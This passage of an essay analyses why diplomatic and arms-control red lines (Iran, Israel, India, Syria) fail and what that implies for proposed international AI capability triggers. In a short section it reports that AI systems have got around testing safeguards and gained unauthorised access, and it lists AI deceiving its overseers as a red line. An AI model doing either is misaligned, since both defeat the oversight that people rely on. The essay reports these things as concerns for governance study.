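# Crossed red lines in diplomacy and arms control, and what they imply for AI triggers

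## What a red line is and what an AI trigger would be

In diplomacy, a red line is a limit that a government sets for another party, with an explicit or implied threat to respond if that party crosses it. The phrase took on that meaning in the 1970s. Governments have drawn red lines around territory, the use of chemical weapons and nuclear programmes. Some of these lines held, but others did not. Syria's government used chemical weapons after an American warning, Iran enriched uranium past levels that other states had called unacceptable, and North Korea tested nuclear weapons. The responses came late, fell short of the threats or never came. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and heads of government have proposed similar limits for artificial intelligence. Under these proposals, governments would restrict or halt AI development, or at least meet, once AI systems reached a stated capability.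 The history of the older red lines is some evidence of how the new ones would fare.

### The promise inside the threat

Much later writing about threats builds on *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966) by the American economist Thomas Schelling. He argued that a threat exists to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes, usually without being told, that the gunman will not shoot if the listener stops. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling makes the same point in the book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he says that the person under threat has to know what the other side wants of him, and may also need an assurance about what it does not want.

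A red line therefore contains a limit, a response, and a promise to withhold the response while the other side stays short of the limit. The promise makes the threat work, but by making it the declarer (the government or body that sets the line) also tells the other side that everything short of the limit is safe, or at least safer. Schelling's example is Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that the Nationalist government on Formosa, now Taiwan, held in the 1950s. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that whether the United States responded to an attack on Quemoy would depend on whether they saw it as the start of an assault on Formosa itself. Schelling took this to mean that Washington would tolerate a Communist attack that was clearly limited to Quemoy, and that Beijing had to design its attack to make that limit clear. Much of the trouble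 with red lines comes from what the other side does while staying short of the limit.

Before a red line is crossed, the declarer only has to wait, because the other side chooses whether and when to test the threat. Schelling called this deterrence. After a crossing, a declarer that wants the other side to go back has to make the first move, and Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats of that sort. These threats are harder to make. "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, but "go back" leaves open how far, and without a deadline the other side can delay indefinitely. It is also harder to convince the other side that retreating will end the demands, since a party that retreats one mile under pressure has reason to expect a demand for a second. In the cases that follow, enforcement means both carrying out the threatened response and using the threat after a crossing to get the crossing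 reversed.

### What a red line is not

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct. People who break one meet disapproval, but nobody in particular has promised to respond. A legal ban creates a duty and may come with inspectors and procedures. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing organisation to investigate alleged breaches, but the other members and the UN Security Council still have to choose a response when a member breaks it. When a government draws a red line over the same act, it also stakes its reputation on responding.

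A bargaining position also differs from a red line in that the party holding it can trade it for a better offer and lose little. Schelling thought the whole purpose of attaching honour and reputation to a commitment was to make it hard to get out of at short notice. In practice the categories overlap. The United States did not use force against the Berlin Wall, and its commitment to East Berlin was vague, but enough people expected some reaction that American officials had to argue afterwards that the wall had violated none of their country's essential rights. The line in that case came largely from other people's expectations.

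The distinction matters because AI campaigners use "red line" for something closer to a ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the best-known such campaign, defines red lines as internationally agreed prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. In the diplomatic sense, such a prohibition becomes a red line only when somebody threatens to respond to a breach.

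### From a crossing to a response

A trigger is a condition that parties agree on in advance and that should set off a stated action when it is met. In the purest version, Schelling's minefield, the mines explode when an intruder crosses, and nobody has to decide anything. Triggers in laws, treaties and diplomacy rarely work like that. Somebody has to notice the crossing, and the governments that matter have to agree that it happened, decide to act, and then act. A failure at any of these steps can leave a crossing without a response, and success at one step is a poor guide to success at the next.

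In 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the technical argument concerned whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Fred Charles Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that year in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who expected to gain even if caught. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, where he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough". A state would go ahead with a breach if it thought it could discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction.

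In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Brad Roberts (2001) describes how Iklé considered the possible reactions to a detected treaty violation and found most of them weak. World opinion would fade, because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured state might drop them to protect long-term policies it cared about more than punishing a past breach. If it only restored its forces to where they would have been without the treaty, the violator would risk nothing by cheating. The violator would gain if the cheating went unnoticed, and if it was caught, both sides would be back where they started. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured state would have to go further and make what he called a double sacrifice,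 spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

Enforcing a red line burdens the enforcer, and the other side can work out how much. This is the main reason for Iklé's pessimism, and it isn't specific to nuclear tests. The argument would fail if the burden became small or if enough states shared it.

Roberts, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, thought that some of this had happened in the forty years since. The United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with their own compliance bodies, and governments had learned more about when sanctions work. He cited Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s and said sanctions were instrumental in moving its leaders. North Korea's test of a bomb in 2006 weakens that example. Roberts also found that each step had become harder in other respects. Noticing a breach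 in 1961 meant watching Soviet test sites; by 2001 it meant monitoring many kinds of activity in many countries, some of it in privately owned facilities. Agreement had also become harder to reach, partly because defensive biological research is harder to tell from offensive research than a test is from no test. Allies had also stopped trusting American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to act on it.

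He found a similar problem with deciding whether to respond. Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's breach of its nuclear obligations, and East Asian states had shown little interest in Iraq's. Governments have little reason to take on the burden of responding to a breach that does not endanger them.

Two international bodies recur in the nuclear cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and checks states' accounts of their nuclear material, including for the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most states promise never to acquire such weapons. Its board can find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot impose sanctions or use force. The fifteen-member Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. Any of its five permanent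 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution on a matter of substance by voting against it. The inspectors therefore do much of the detection and supply evidence on which governments may agree, but a single permanent member can block the Council from acting on it.

### What scientists and governments have proposed for AI

Under an AI trigger, a specified capability or behaviour of an AI system would set off a halt, a restriction or a meeting of governments. AI companies have written their own thresholds into their safety policies. The proposals for international thresholds come from a group of scientists, a civil society campaign and a coalition of mostly middle-sized states.

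The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued by participants in March 2024, lists five things that no AI system should do. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, take actions that unduly increase its own power, or give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction. It should not carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Finally, it should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. This last line differs in kind from the others because a system that crossed it would also undermine the evidence people need to notice the other crossings.

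The scientists wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers to have to show that their systems would not cross a line. They also wanted access to world markets to depend on whether a country's rules met a common standard, as determined by an international audit. But countries would lose market access for having lax rules, whether or not any system there had crossed a line. To respond to a crossing, the scientists proposed only "enforcement mechanisms", which they did not describe. They also did not specify an amount for "serious financial losses" or say who would judge whether an attack had caused them. No government was a party to the statement, and it is not binding. Later campaigners have mainly used it as a precedent.

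The organisers of the Global Call, the French Center for AI Safety and a non-profit called The Future Society, also cite it. They launched the campaign in September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, and urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025) counted more than 200 prominent signatories at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates. By the summer of 2026 the organisers claimed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former president of Ireland Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban. Several senior people at the companies that the lines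 would bind also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. These employees signed as individuals, however, most of the politicians who signed were out of office, and no government joined.

The signatories named no red lines. The organisers offer examples, such as a ban on giving AI systems nuclear launch authority or on developing systems that humans could not immediately shut down, but endorse none of them and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* complained that the details are "kinda the hard part". There is a case for the omission, since a list precise enough to enforce would have attracted fewer signatures, and governments would have wanted to write their own anyway. But nobody can tell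 that a system has crossed a limit until someone defines it.

The organisers' own timetable was also more modest than their headline demand. They hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and discuss a fuller set in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, on this plan, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would open them, which is a good deal less than a finished agreement. They report that workshops in five countries kept arriving at the same six areas of concern:

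- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- offensive cyber operations
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- the safety of children

This is the campaign's account of its own meetings, and agreement on a topic is some distance from agreement on a limit.

Governments took up the idea on 21 September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The signatories pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states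 to "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Russia is also missing from the list, so the signatories include none of the five governments with a Security Council veto and neither of the two countries that lead in AI. The next day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any effort to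 bring AI under what he called a "globalist scheme", as reported in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted more international cooperation in sensitive fields such as defence and cybersecurity, but said that his country intended to compete in building frontier models.

The call has no legal force and creates no agency, and its signatories did not say which capabilities they had in mind. They also had no settled definition to borrow. The experts the OECD consulted for *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had no universally accepted meaning for the term, and the working definition there ties a capability to a matching safeguard, which is much less than a halt. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observed that the leaders had not openly suggested a slowdown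 either. They proposed a trigger that leads to a meeting. An institution of that kind could help people notice a crossing and agree that it had occurred, but it would then hand the matter to governments, at the point where Iklé expected trouble.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His approach needs far fewer governments to agree, but the US president told the General Assembly that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in".

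The call remains open for other leaders to endorse. Britain signed a separate statement with Norway on 12 November, the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers international governance among other subjects. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative from the start and has since asked for a wider one. On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the start of December 2026, the institution is still an idea for states to explore, and there is no sign of the agreement that the Global Call wanted by the end of the month. Guterres's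 timetable runs to November 2027, almost eleven months after that deadline.

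## Four weaknesses that let a line be passed without a response

Some red lines are easier to get past than others, often because of how they are drawn. In 2017 the political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller developed a theory of why this is so for governments that try to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Such a government can forbid many different acts, such as building certain reactors, enriching uranium, assembling a weapon or testing one. Each choice gives the crossing party, meaning whoever passes the line, a different way to make progress while keeping the punishment small. Altman and Miller identified four weaknesses that a crossing party can exploit. A line can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

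These weaknesses are matters of degree, and one line can have several. Altman and Miller also warned that a line's weakness may not be the reason somebody crossed it. The other side may have wanted the bomb badly enough to cross a well-drawn line too.

### How each weakness works

A line is arbitrary when nothing sets one side of it apart from the other. A coastline is a conspicuous place to stop, and so is the difference between using a nuclear weapon and not using one, but a percentage usually isn't. The enrichment level of uranium is the share of it that consists of the fissile isotope uranium-235, which is about 0.7 percent in nature, 3 to 5 percent in the fuel of most power reactors and usually about 90 percent in weapons. In the 1980s the United States told Pakistan not to enrich beyond 5 percent. The limit was clear, but uranium at 6 percent is nearly the same as uranium at 5, and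 a president who cut off an ally over the difference would have had trouble explaining why.

The crossing party exploits an arbitrary line with salami tactics, advancing in steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response. The phrase goes back at least to the 1940s and the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted of cutting off his rivals "like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, presents a formal model that helps explain why a sensible government may tolerate each step. The government will retaliate only if the losses it expects to prevent, now and later, are greater than those it expects from retaliating. Because each step is small, retaliating prevents little immediate loss. The later losses may be large, but the government doesn't know how far the other side means to go, and the other side has every reason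 to present the latest step as the last.

An imprecise line leaves it unclear which acts would cross it. In November 2021 Robert Malley, the American envoy for Iran, said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear programme came "too close for comfort". No Iranian official could have worked out from this how much uranium was too much. The crossing party acts on the reading that suits it. If the declarer then punishes it, the declarer seems to be making up the rule afterwards, and governments that would rather stay out of the dispute have an excuse to do so. A precise line can still be arbitrary, as Pakistan's was, and repeating a vague warning doesn't make it more precise.

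A line is unverifiable when the declarer cannot reliably detect a crossing or cannot prove it to anyone else. The crossing party hides or denies the work, and the declarer has to threaten sanctions or war over a suspicion that may be wrong. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had large holdings of weapons of mass destruction and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the Bush administration used that judgement to justify the 2003 invasion. Later reviews, as the political scientist James Lebovic recalls in *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016), found that the agencies had been captives of the belief that Iraq had not destroyed its illicit weapons. A government that remembers Iraq will want better evidence the next time, and a careful crossing party can keep that evidence hidden.

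A line is incomplete if the other side can reach its goal by another route. There are two ways to make the material for a bomb: enriching uranium, or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is called reprocessing. If a government threatens to respond only to reprocessing, the other side can enrich uranium without crossing the line, and the government will have no breach to punish, however good its intelligence. The government can draw a second line at a later stage of enrichment, but the other side will ask why an activity that drew no threat last year draws one now.

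### The evidence from land seizures

Altman had already tested part of this reasoning on territory. He studied the fait accompli, in which one side takes something before the other can respond, leaving the other to accept the loss or escalate. In 2018 slides titled *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, he compared it to a criminal grabbing a man's wallet and betting that the man won't attack to get it back. His standard example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), he counted 112 such seizures, which he calls land grabs, from 1918 to 2016. Over roughly the same period, states were about nine times as likely to gain territory by taking it as by threatening the owner into handing it over.

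In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a "gray area", meaning either an island lying awkwardly between the main territories of two states or a stretch of land where the border is ambiguous. He found that states that seized land in these areas were more likely to keep it without a war, and argued that this was why they chose them. By his count in 2018, states had seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only the Argentine seizure of the Falklands had led to war. No third country had ever fired a shot to defend the victim.

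There are several reasons to be careful with the two-thirds figure. The data include only land grabs that happened, so they omit any line that deterred everyone. The figure would also be more informative alongside a count of the gray areas that nobody seized. Most land is not disputed, so two thirds is probably far more than chance would produce. But states may grab disputed land simply because they believe it is theirs, which would produce much the same pattern as the theory predicts. Deciding which borders were ambiguous also takes judgement, especially when the state that seized the land had an interest in calling the border unclear.

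The figure also covers only territory, which is one part of the theory. Soldiers on an island are easy to see, so the data are of little use for studying unverifiable lines. They also support the idea of salami tactics less than one might expect. Altman found only a few pairs of countries since 1918 in which one repeatedly took land from the other in peacetime, among them India and China around 1960 and several of the states that claim the Spratly Islands. Most land grabs were one-off events. Nuclear programmes may suit small steps better, because an enrichment percentage or a number of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) can rise a little at a time.

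Altman has since extended the data to 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024 for his book, *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's notice of the book (2026), small seizures have persisted while large conquests have become rarer. He also finds that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, and that the motives often involved image, domestic politics and ambitious officers. This suggests that challengers don't always study the line carefully for gaps. Some find a gap by luck, and others mistakenly think they have found one and end up at war.

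### Israel's pledge and India's "peaceful" explosion

Since the 1960s Israel's leaders have said that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968 the United States was deciding whether to sell Israel Phantom fighter-bombers, and it wanted a promise that Israel would not acquire nuclear weapons. That November Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. Rabin suggested that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested it nor made it public. Warnke held that physical possession counted as introduction. The two governments never settled the question, and the sale went ahead. By then Israel had probably already put together its first crude devices.

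This line was imprecise because the two sides defined its key word differently. It was also hard to verify, since American scientists had been visiting Israel's reactor at Dimona for several years without finding proof of a weapons programme. Enforcing it would have been awkward too, as the Israelis could foresee. To punish Israel for having the bomb, the United States would have had to announce that Israel had it, which would have put pressure on Arab governments to get one and on the Soviet Union to help them. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that, at a minimum, the United States might want to keep Israel's possession from becoming an established international fact. Nixon stopped pressing Israel after he met its prime minister, Golda Meir, that September. Israel went on to build an arsenal without an acknowledged test.

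On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase sounded more plausible then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has an article on sharing the benefits. But a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so the treaty bars members without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose.

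India had not joined the treaty, but it had promised Canada and the United States that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes only. It made the plutonium in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water. In 1970 American officials had told India that they would not regard an explosive as peaceful. India nevertheless relied on the word "peaceful", and the disagreement over its meaning became a reason to argue about the promise and delay punishing the breach.

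Canada broke off nuclear cooperation with India. The United States complained mildly and kept supplying fuel for India's power reactors. Lebovic calls the worldwide reaction "notably tame" compared with the reaction to India's 1998 tests, which India openly described as military. The countries that sold nuclear technology did tighten their export rules after 1974, which made a test harder for the next country but did little to penalise India. India's leaders held back from making usable weapons for years afterwards, so the Americans who chose to wait were partly right about what the test meant.

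Both cases fit the theory, but neither proves that the weakness caused the inaction. The United States had strong reasons to stay on good terms with Israel, and little desire in 1974 to quarrel with India. If the promises had been exact, Washington might have looked for another way to avoid responding. The vague wording made it much easier to do nothing, because no president had to admit publicly that he had dropped a threat.

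### Four candidate lines for Iran

The theory is more useful for comparing possible red lines before anyone draws them. Eric Brewer, a former US National Security Council official, and Nicholas Miller, Altman's co-author, took this up in *A Redline for Iran?* (2021). Every president since George W. Bush had said that all options were open to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. For most of that time, none had to decide which Iranian act would lead to an attack, because Iran was many months or years away from having enough material for a bomb. By December 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was probably down to about a month. Brewer and Miller therefore wanted the Biden administration to consider which specific advances were worth threatening force to prevent.

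Four candidates come up again and again in the debate. Measured against the four tests, they do very differently:

| Possible line | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Unverifiable? | Incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set quantity of enriched uranium | Partly; the amount needed for a bomb depends on its design | No, if it names a weight and an enrichment level | No, at sites under inspection | Yes; more centrifuges shorten the breakout time without adding to the stock |
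| Work on a warhead | No | Yes; some of the research has other uses | Yes | Hardly; every bomb needs this work |
| A nuclear test | No | No | No | Yes; a state can prepare an arsenal first |
| Enrichment to 90 percent | A little | No | No, at sites under inspection | Partly; material can pile up just below it |

Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, proposed a red line on quantity at the United Nations in September 2012, saying that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. The argument for such a limit is that making the material is most of the work, and the remaining steps are short and easy to hide. Lebovic objects that adding to a stock of 20 percent enriched uranium is no more dangerous than adding centrifuges that make low-enriched uranium, since the extra centrifuges could eventually supply a large arsenal. Iran could stay within the limit and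 still shorten its path to a bomb by adding centrifuges.

A line on warhead work is closest to what people fear, but it is the hardest to police. Brewer and Miller thought that Iran would need another year or two to make a weapon that a missile could carry, and that this stage would be much harder to detect and stop because inspectors do not track it. In June 2024, American and Israeli officials disclosed that Iran had been running computer models of the kind a weapons designer would use, and the United States reportedly sent a private warning, according to *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) by JINSA, an American policy institute that favours a hard line on Iran. The evidence came from intelligence agencies, and computer modelling is far short of building a bomb. A president who wanted to bomb Iran over it would have had to persuade other governments both that the modelling had happened and that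 it was serious enough to justify an attack.

By contrast, instruments around the world would detect a nuclear test, and nobody could mistake it for anything else. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who defends the test as the best standard, adds that earlier lines can backfire, because a state that others already treat as guilty has less to lose by building a bomb. He and Matthew Gratias also doubt that any state now seeking nuclear weapons could build an untested arsenal, as Israel did. Lebovic accepts much of this but thinks the line comes too late. Iran could enrich and hide a large amount of uranium, build several simple devices and then test one. By then, an attacker would face many scattered targets instead of a few exposed ones, and it would not know how many bombs were left.

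Brewer and Miller preferred to draw the line at 90 percent enrichment. The number is exact, and inspectors can measure it by taking samples at a known plant. A country enriching to that level would struggle to give a civilian reason for it. Unlike a nuclear test, crossing the line would also give a warning before the warhead was finished. The number is a little arbitrary, because nothing is physically special about 90 percent and the Hiroshima bomb used uranium enriched to about 80 percent on average. But specialists and governments already call uranium at that level weapons-grade, and a shared label gives people a place to stop.

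The line still has two problems. First, most of the enrichment work is already done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent, and Iran could store as much of it as it liked without crossing the line. If it then decided to go further, it could have enough for a bomb within weeks, perhaps before other governments had agreed on what to do. Second, Iran could enrich uranium at a secret plant. It admitted to building its enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom only after others had found out about them. An exact limit on enrichment depends on inspectors' access and gives little protection at a site they have never visited.

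### Sharp lines and vague ones

A government that announces it will attack if a rival enriches uranium to 90 percent also tells the rival that it probably won't attack at 60. This is the oldest objection to sharp lines, and it follows from Schelling's point that every threat contains a promise. In Lebovic's phrase, the target can "snuggle up to the line". A sharp line also forces the government that drew it to act once somebody crosses it, largely to protect its reputation, whether or not acting still makes sense. Altman and Kathleen Powers made a similar argument in *When Redlines Fail* (2022), written while Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border. They argued that an adversary can ignore a public line and leave the United States to follow through or look weak, but they did not want governments to give up red lines altogether.

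The Obama administration seems to have shared these worries. A Carnegie Endowment review of officials' public statements on Iran (2012) found most of them carefully worded to deter Iran and reassure allies while avoiding escalation, or at least premature escalation. President Obama's stated limit was that Iran must not acquire a nuclear weapon, but he did not say at what point a programme becomes a weapon. A vague line like this lets a government choose when to act. It can also leave the other side unsure where the line is, so a cautious opponent may stay well back.

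Michael Singh of the Washington Institute argued in *Defining Our Red Lines* (2012) that clear limits would help diplomacy and make war less likely. In his account, Iran had expanded its programme step by step while taking care to avoid a full conflict with the West. A government that behaves this way will want to know where the limit is. Later events give his side another argument. Presidents kept the line vague, but Iran did not stay well back, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. This doesn't show that a sharp line would have done better, since a limit at 90 percent would have permitted everything Iran had done by then. But the advance that critics expect under a sharp line also happens under a vague one, and a sharp line at least sets a point where the advance should stop.

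Separating the demand from the response resolves part of the disagreement. A government can say exactly what it forbids and stay vague about what it will do, and Altman's later study of the Cuban missile crisis found that declarers often do best that way. It can also attach smaller penalties to steps short of the line. Neither measure makes a line reliable. In his 2018 slides Altman warned that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea" and put more trust in tripwires, such as the Western troops in Cold War Berlin, whom the Soviet Union could not have dislodged without attacking them. Nuclear programmes offer no obvious equivalent. Inspectors come closest, since expelling them gives a warning, but doing so is far less dangerous than attacking troops.

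Lebovic's deeper complaint is about the search for the right number. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran and, on many of the usual measures, would be the greater danger. Nobody threatens to bomb them, because nobody thinks they mean to build a bomb and use it. He sees the same mistake in the Cold War, when Americans argued for decades about missile counts and treaty loopholes while really disagreeing about what the Soviet Union wanted. Agreement came in the late 1980s, after Soviet leaders accepted deep cuts and on-site inspections. By then, American opinions about Soviet intentions had changed, although the Soviet nuclear force had not changed much.

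On Iran, he argues, people choose their line to suit what they already believe. Those who think a bomb would do Iran little good prefer a distant or blurry line, while those who think Iran would use a bomb, or hide behind it while attacking its neighbours, want a close one. Israel also had reason to set its line early, because its air force could do less damage to buried plants than America's could. Two allies could therefore look at the same enrichment figures and disagree about whether Iran had gone too far.

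Lebovic is right that a technical limit cannot settle how much a crossing matters. The Indian and Israeli cases support him, since the United States judged both countries largely by what it thought they would do with a bomb. But his alternative, judging intentions, is hard to use because intentions are less visible than enrichment levels. His own account of Iraq describes what happened when a government was sure of another's intentions and was wrong. Inspectors can measure uranium and show the result to a government that distrusts the United States, but they have no comparable way to measure motives.

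## Syria, 2012 to 2018: deciding whether to act once the line is crossed

Governments can have good evidence that a red line was crossed and still have to decide how to respond. This happened in Syria, where investigators found sarin, a nerve agent, in soil and blood, and several governments agreed on who had used it.

Syria's civil war grew out of protests that President Bashar al-Assad's forces tried to crush in 2011. His government had one of the world's largest stocks of chemical weapons. In July 2012 a foreign ministry spokesman came close to admitting this when he said that Syria would use such weapons only against an outside attacker. American officials worried that Assad would gas his own people and that he would lose control of the weapons to armed groups.

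### What Obama said

On 20 August 2012 President Obama made an unannounced appearance at a press briefing. According to the White House transcript, he took questions on other subjects before Chuck Todd of NBC asked whether he might use American forces in Syria, if only to keep the chemical weapons there safe.

Obama replied that he had not ordered military engagement at that point. He added that his government had made clear to Assad and others that its red line would be crossed if "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons were moved or used, and he said that such a step would alter his "calculus". Asked again whether the weapons were safe, he said he was not absolutely confident and warned of "enormous consequences" for "movement on the chemical weapons front or the use of chemical weapons."

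Within a minute, Obama had set two different limits, one on moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons and the other on any movement or "use". Firing a few sarin shells would fall short of the first limit but would certainly cross the second. Both limits covered moving weapons, yet when the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said in September that Syria had moved some of its stock to make it safer, nobody in Washington treated that as a crossing. When Obama repeated the warning in December, he spoke only of use.

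Obama was also vague about how he would respond. A change in his "calculus" was only a change in his thinking, and "enormous consequences" could mean anything from sanctions to an invasion. The next day Democracy Now!'s *Obama Threatens Military Action if Syria Uses Chemical Weapons* (2012) reported the remark as a warning of American military action, and most people have remembered it that way. Vagueness about the response can help a declarer whose demand is exact, but Obama's demand was vague too.

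Obama also did not say whose evidence would count. It could have come from US intelligence agencies, allied laboratories or UN inspectors, and after the Iraq war many people would not trust US intelligence alone.

### The attacks of early 2013

Reports of gas attacks began in Homs in December 2012. On 19 March 2013 a reported attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, killed about two dozen people, some of them Syrian soldiers, and each side blamed the other. The Syrian government asked the United Nations to investigate. Britain and France wanted the UN to examine other reported attacks as well, but Damascus refused, and the argument over access lasted for months. The inspectors, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, reached Damascus on 18 August.

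In a letter of 25 April, the White House told two senators that American intelligence agencies believed "with varying degrees of confidence" that Assad's government had used sarin on a small scale. Officials added that this was not enough to act on, because they could not establish the chain of custody, the record of who had handled a sample between the victim and the laboratory. Five days later, Obama said he did not know how or when the weapons had been used, or who had used them.

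There were reasonable grounds for this caution. The samples had come out of a war zone through people who wanted American help. In May, Carla Del Ponte, a member of a separate UN commission on Syria, said there were strong suspicions that rebels had used sarin, and the commission then said it had reached no such conclusion. But Obama had set no standard of proof in August 2012. He set a demanding one after the first reports came in, when a lower standard would have obliged him to act.

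On 13 June the White House announced that it now had high confidence that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times in the past year, killing between 100 and 150 people. In response, Obama decided to give military support to the armed opposition. His aides would not describe the support in public, but officials told reporters that it consisted of small arms and ammunition, and the first deliveries arrived around September. Obama had said that using chemical weapons would change his calculus, and it did, but only slightly. The decision came nearly three months after Khan al-Assal, and Assad could easily absorb the penalty.

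The small attacks worked like salami tactics, whether or not the Syrian government planned them that way, because each killed too few people for a war over it to seem proportionate. On the day of the largest attack, a reporter at the White House briefing said at least one use of chemical weapons had already been confirmed and asked about the president's red line, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript.

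### From Ghouta to Resolution 2118

Before dawn on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus. Obama told CNN that the attack was "a big event of grave concern" and that he had little time to decide what to do. He also expressed concern about attacking another country without a UN mandate or evidence he could present.

Estimates of the death toll differed widely. American intelligence agencies put it at 1,429, including at least 426 children, while British intelligence said at least 350. French analysts confirmed 281 deaths from videos but thought the toll could be as high as 1,500, and Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths at three hospitals that it supported. The low figures are mostly counts of confirmed deaths, and the high ones are estimates of the whole toll. Recent accounts, such as *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered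 in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), usually give a figure of about 1,400. Even the lowest count far exceeded the toll of any attack that spring, and the attack was clearly large enough to meet Obama's threshold of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons.

Sellström's inspectors were already in Damascus, a few miles away. Syria let them into Ghouta on 26 August, and three weeks later they reported clear and convincing evidence that rockets had delivered sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to name the culprit, but Western governments quickly did so themselves. In an assessment released on 30 August, the United States said with high confidence that Assad's government was responsible, partly because satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory about ninety minutes before the first reports of gas on social media. Russia and Syria blamed the rebels. But the governments considering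 a strike had no serious doubt about who was responsible, so the remaining obstacle was deciding whether to act.

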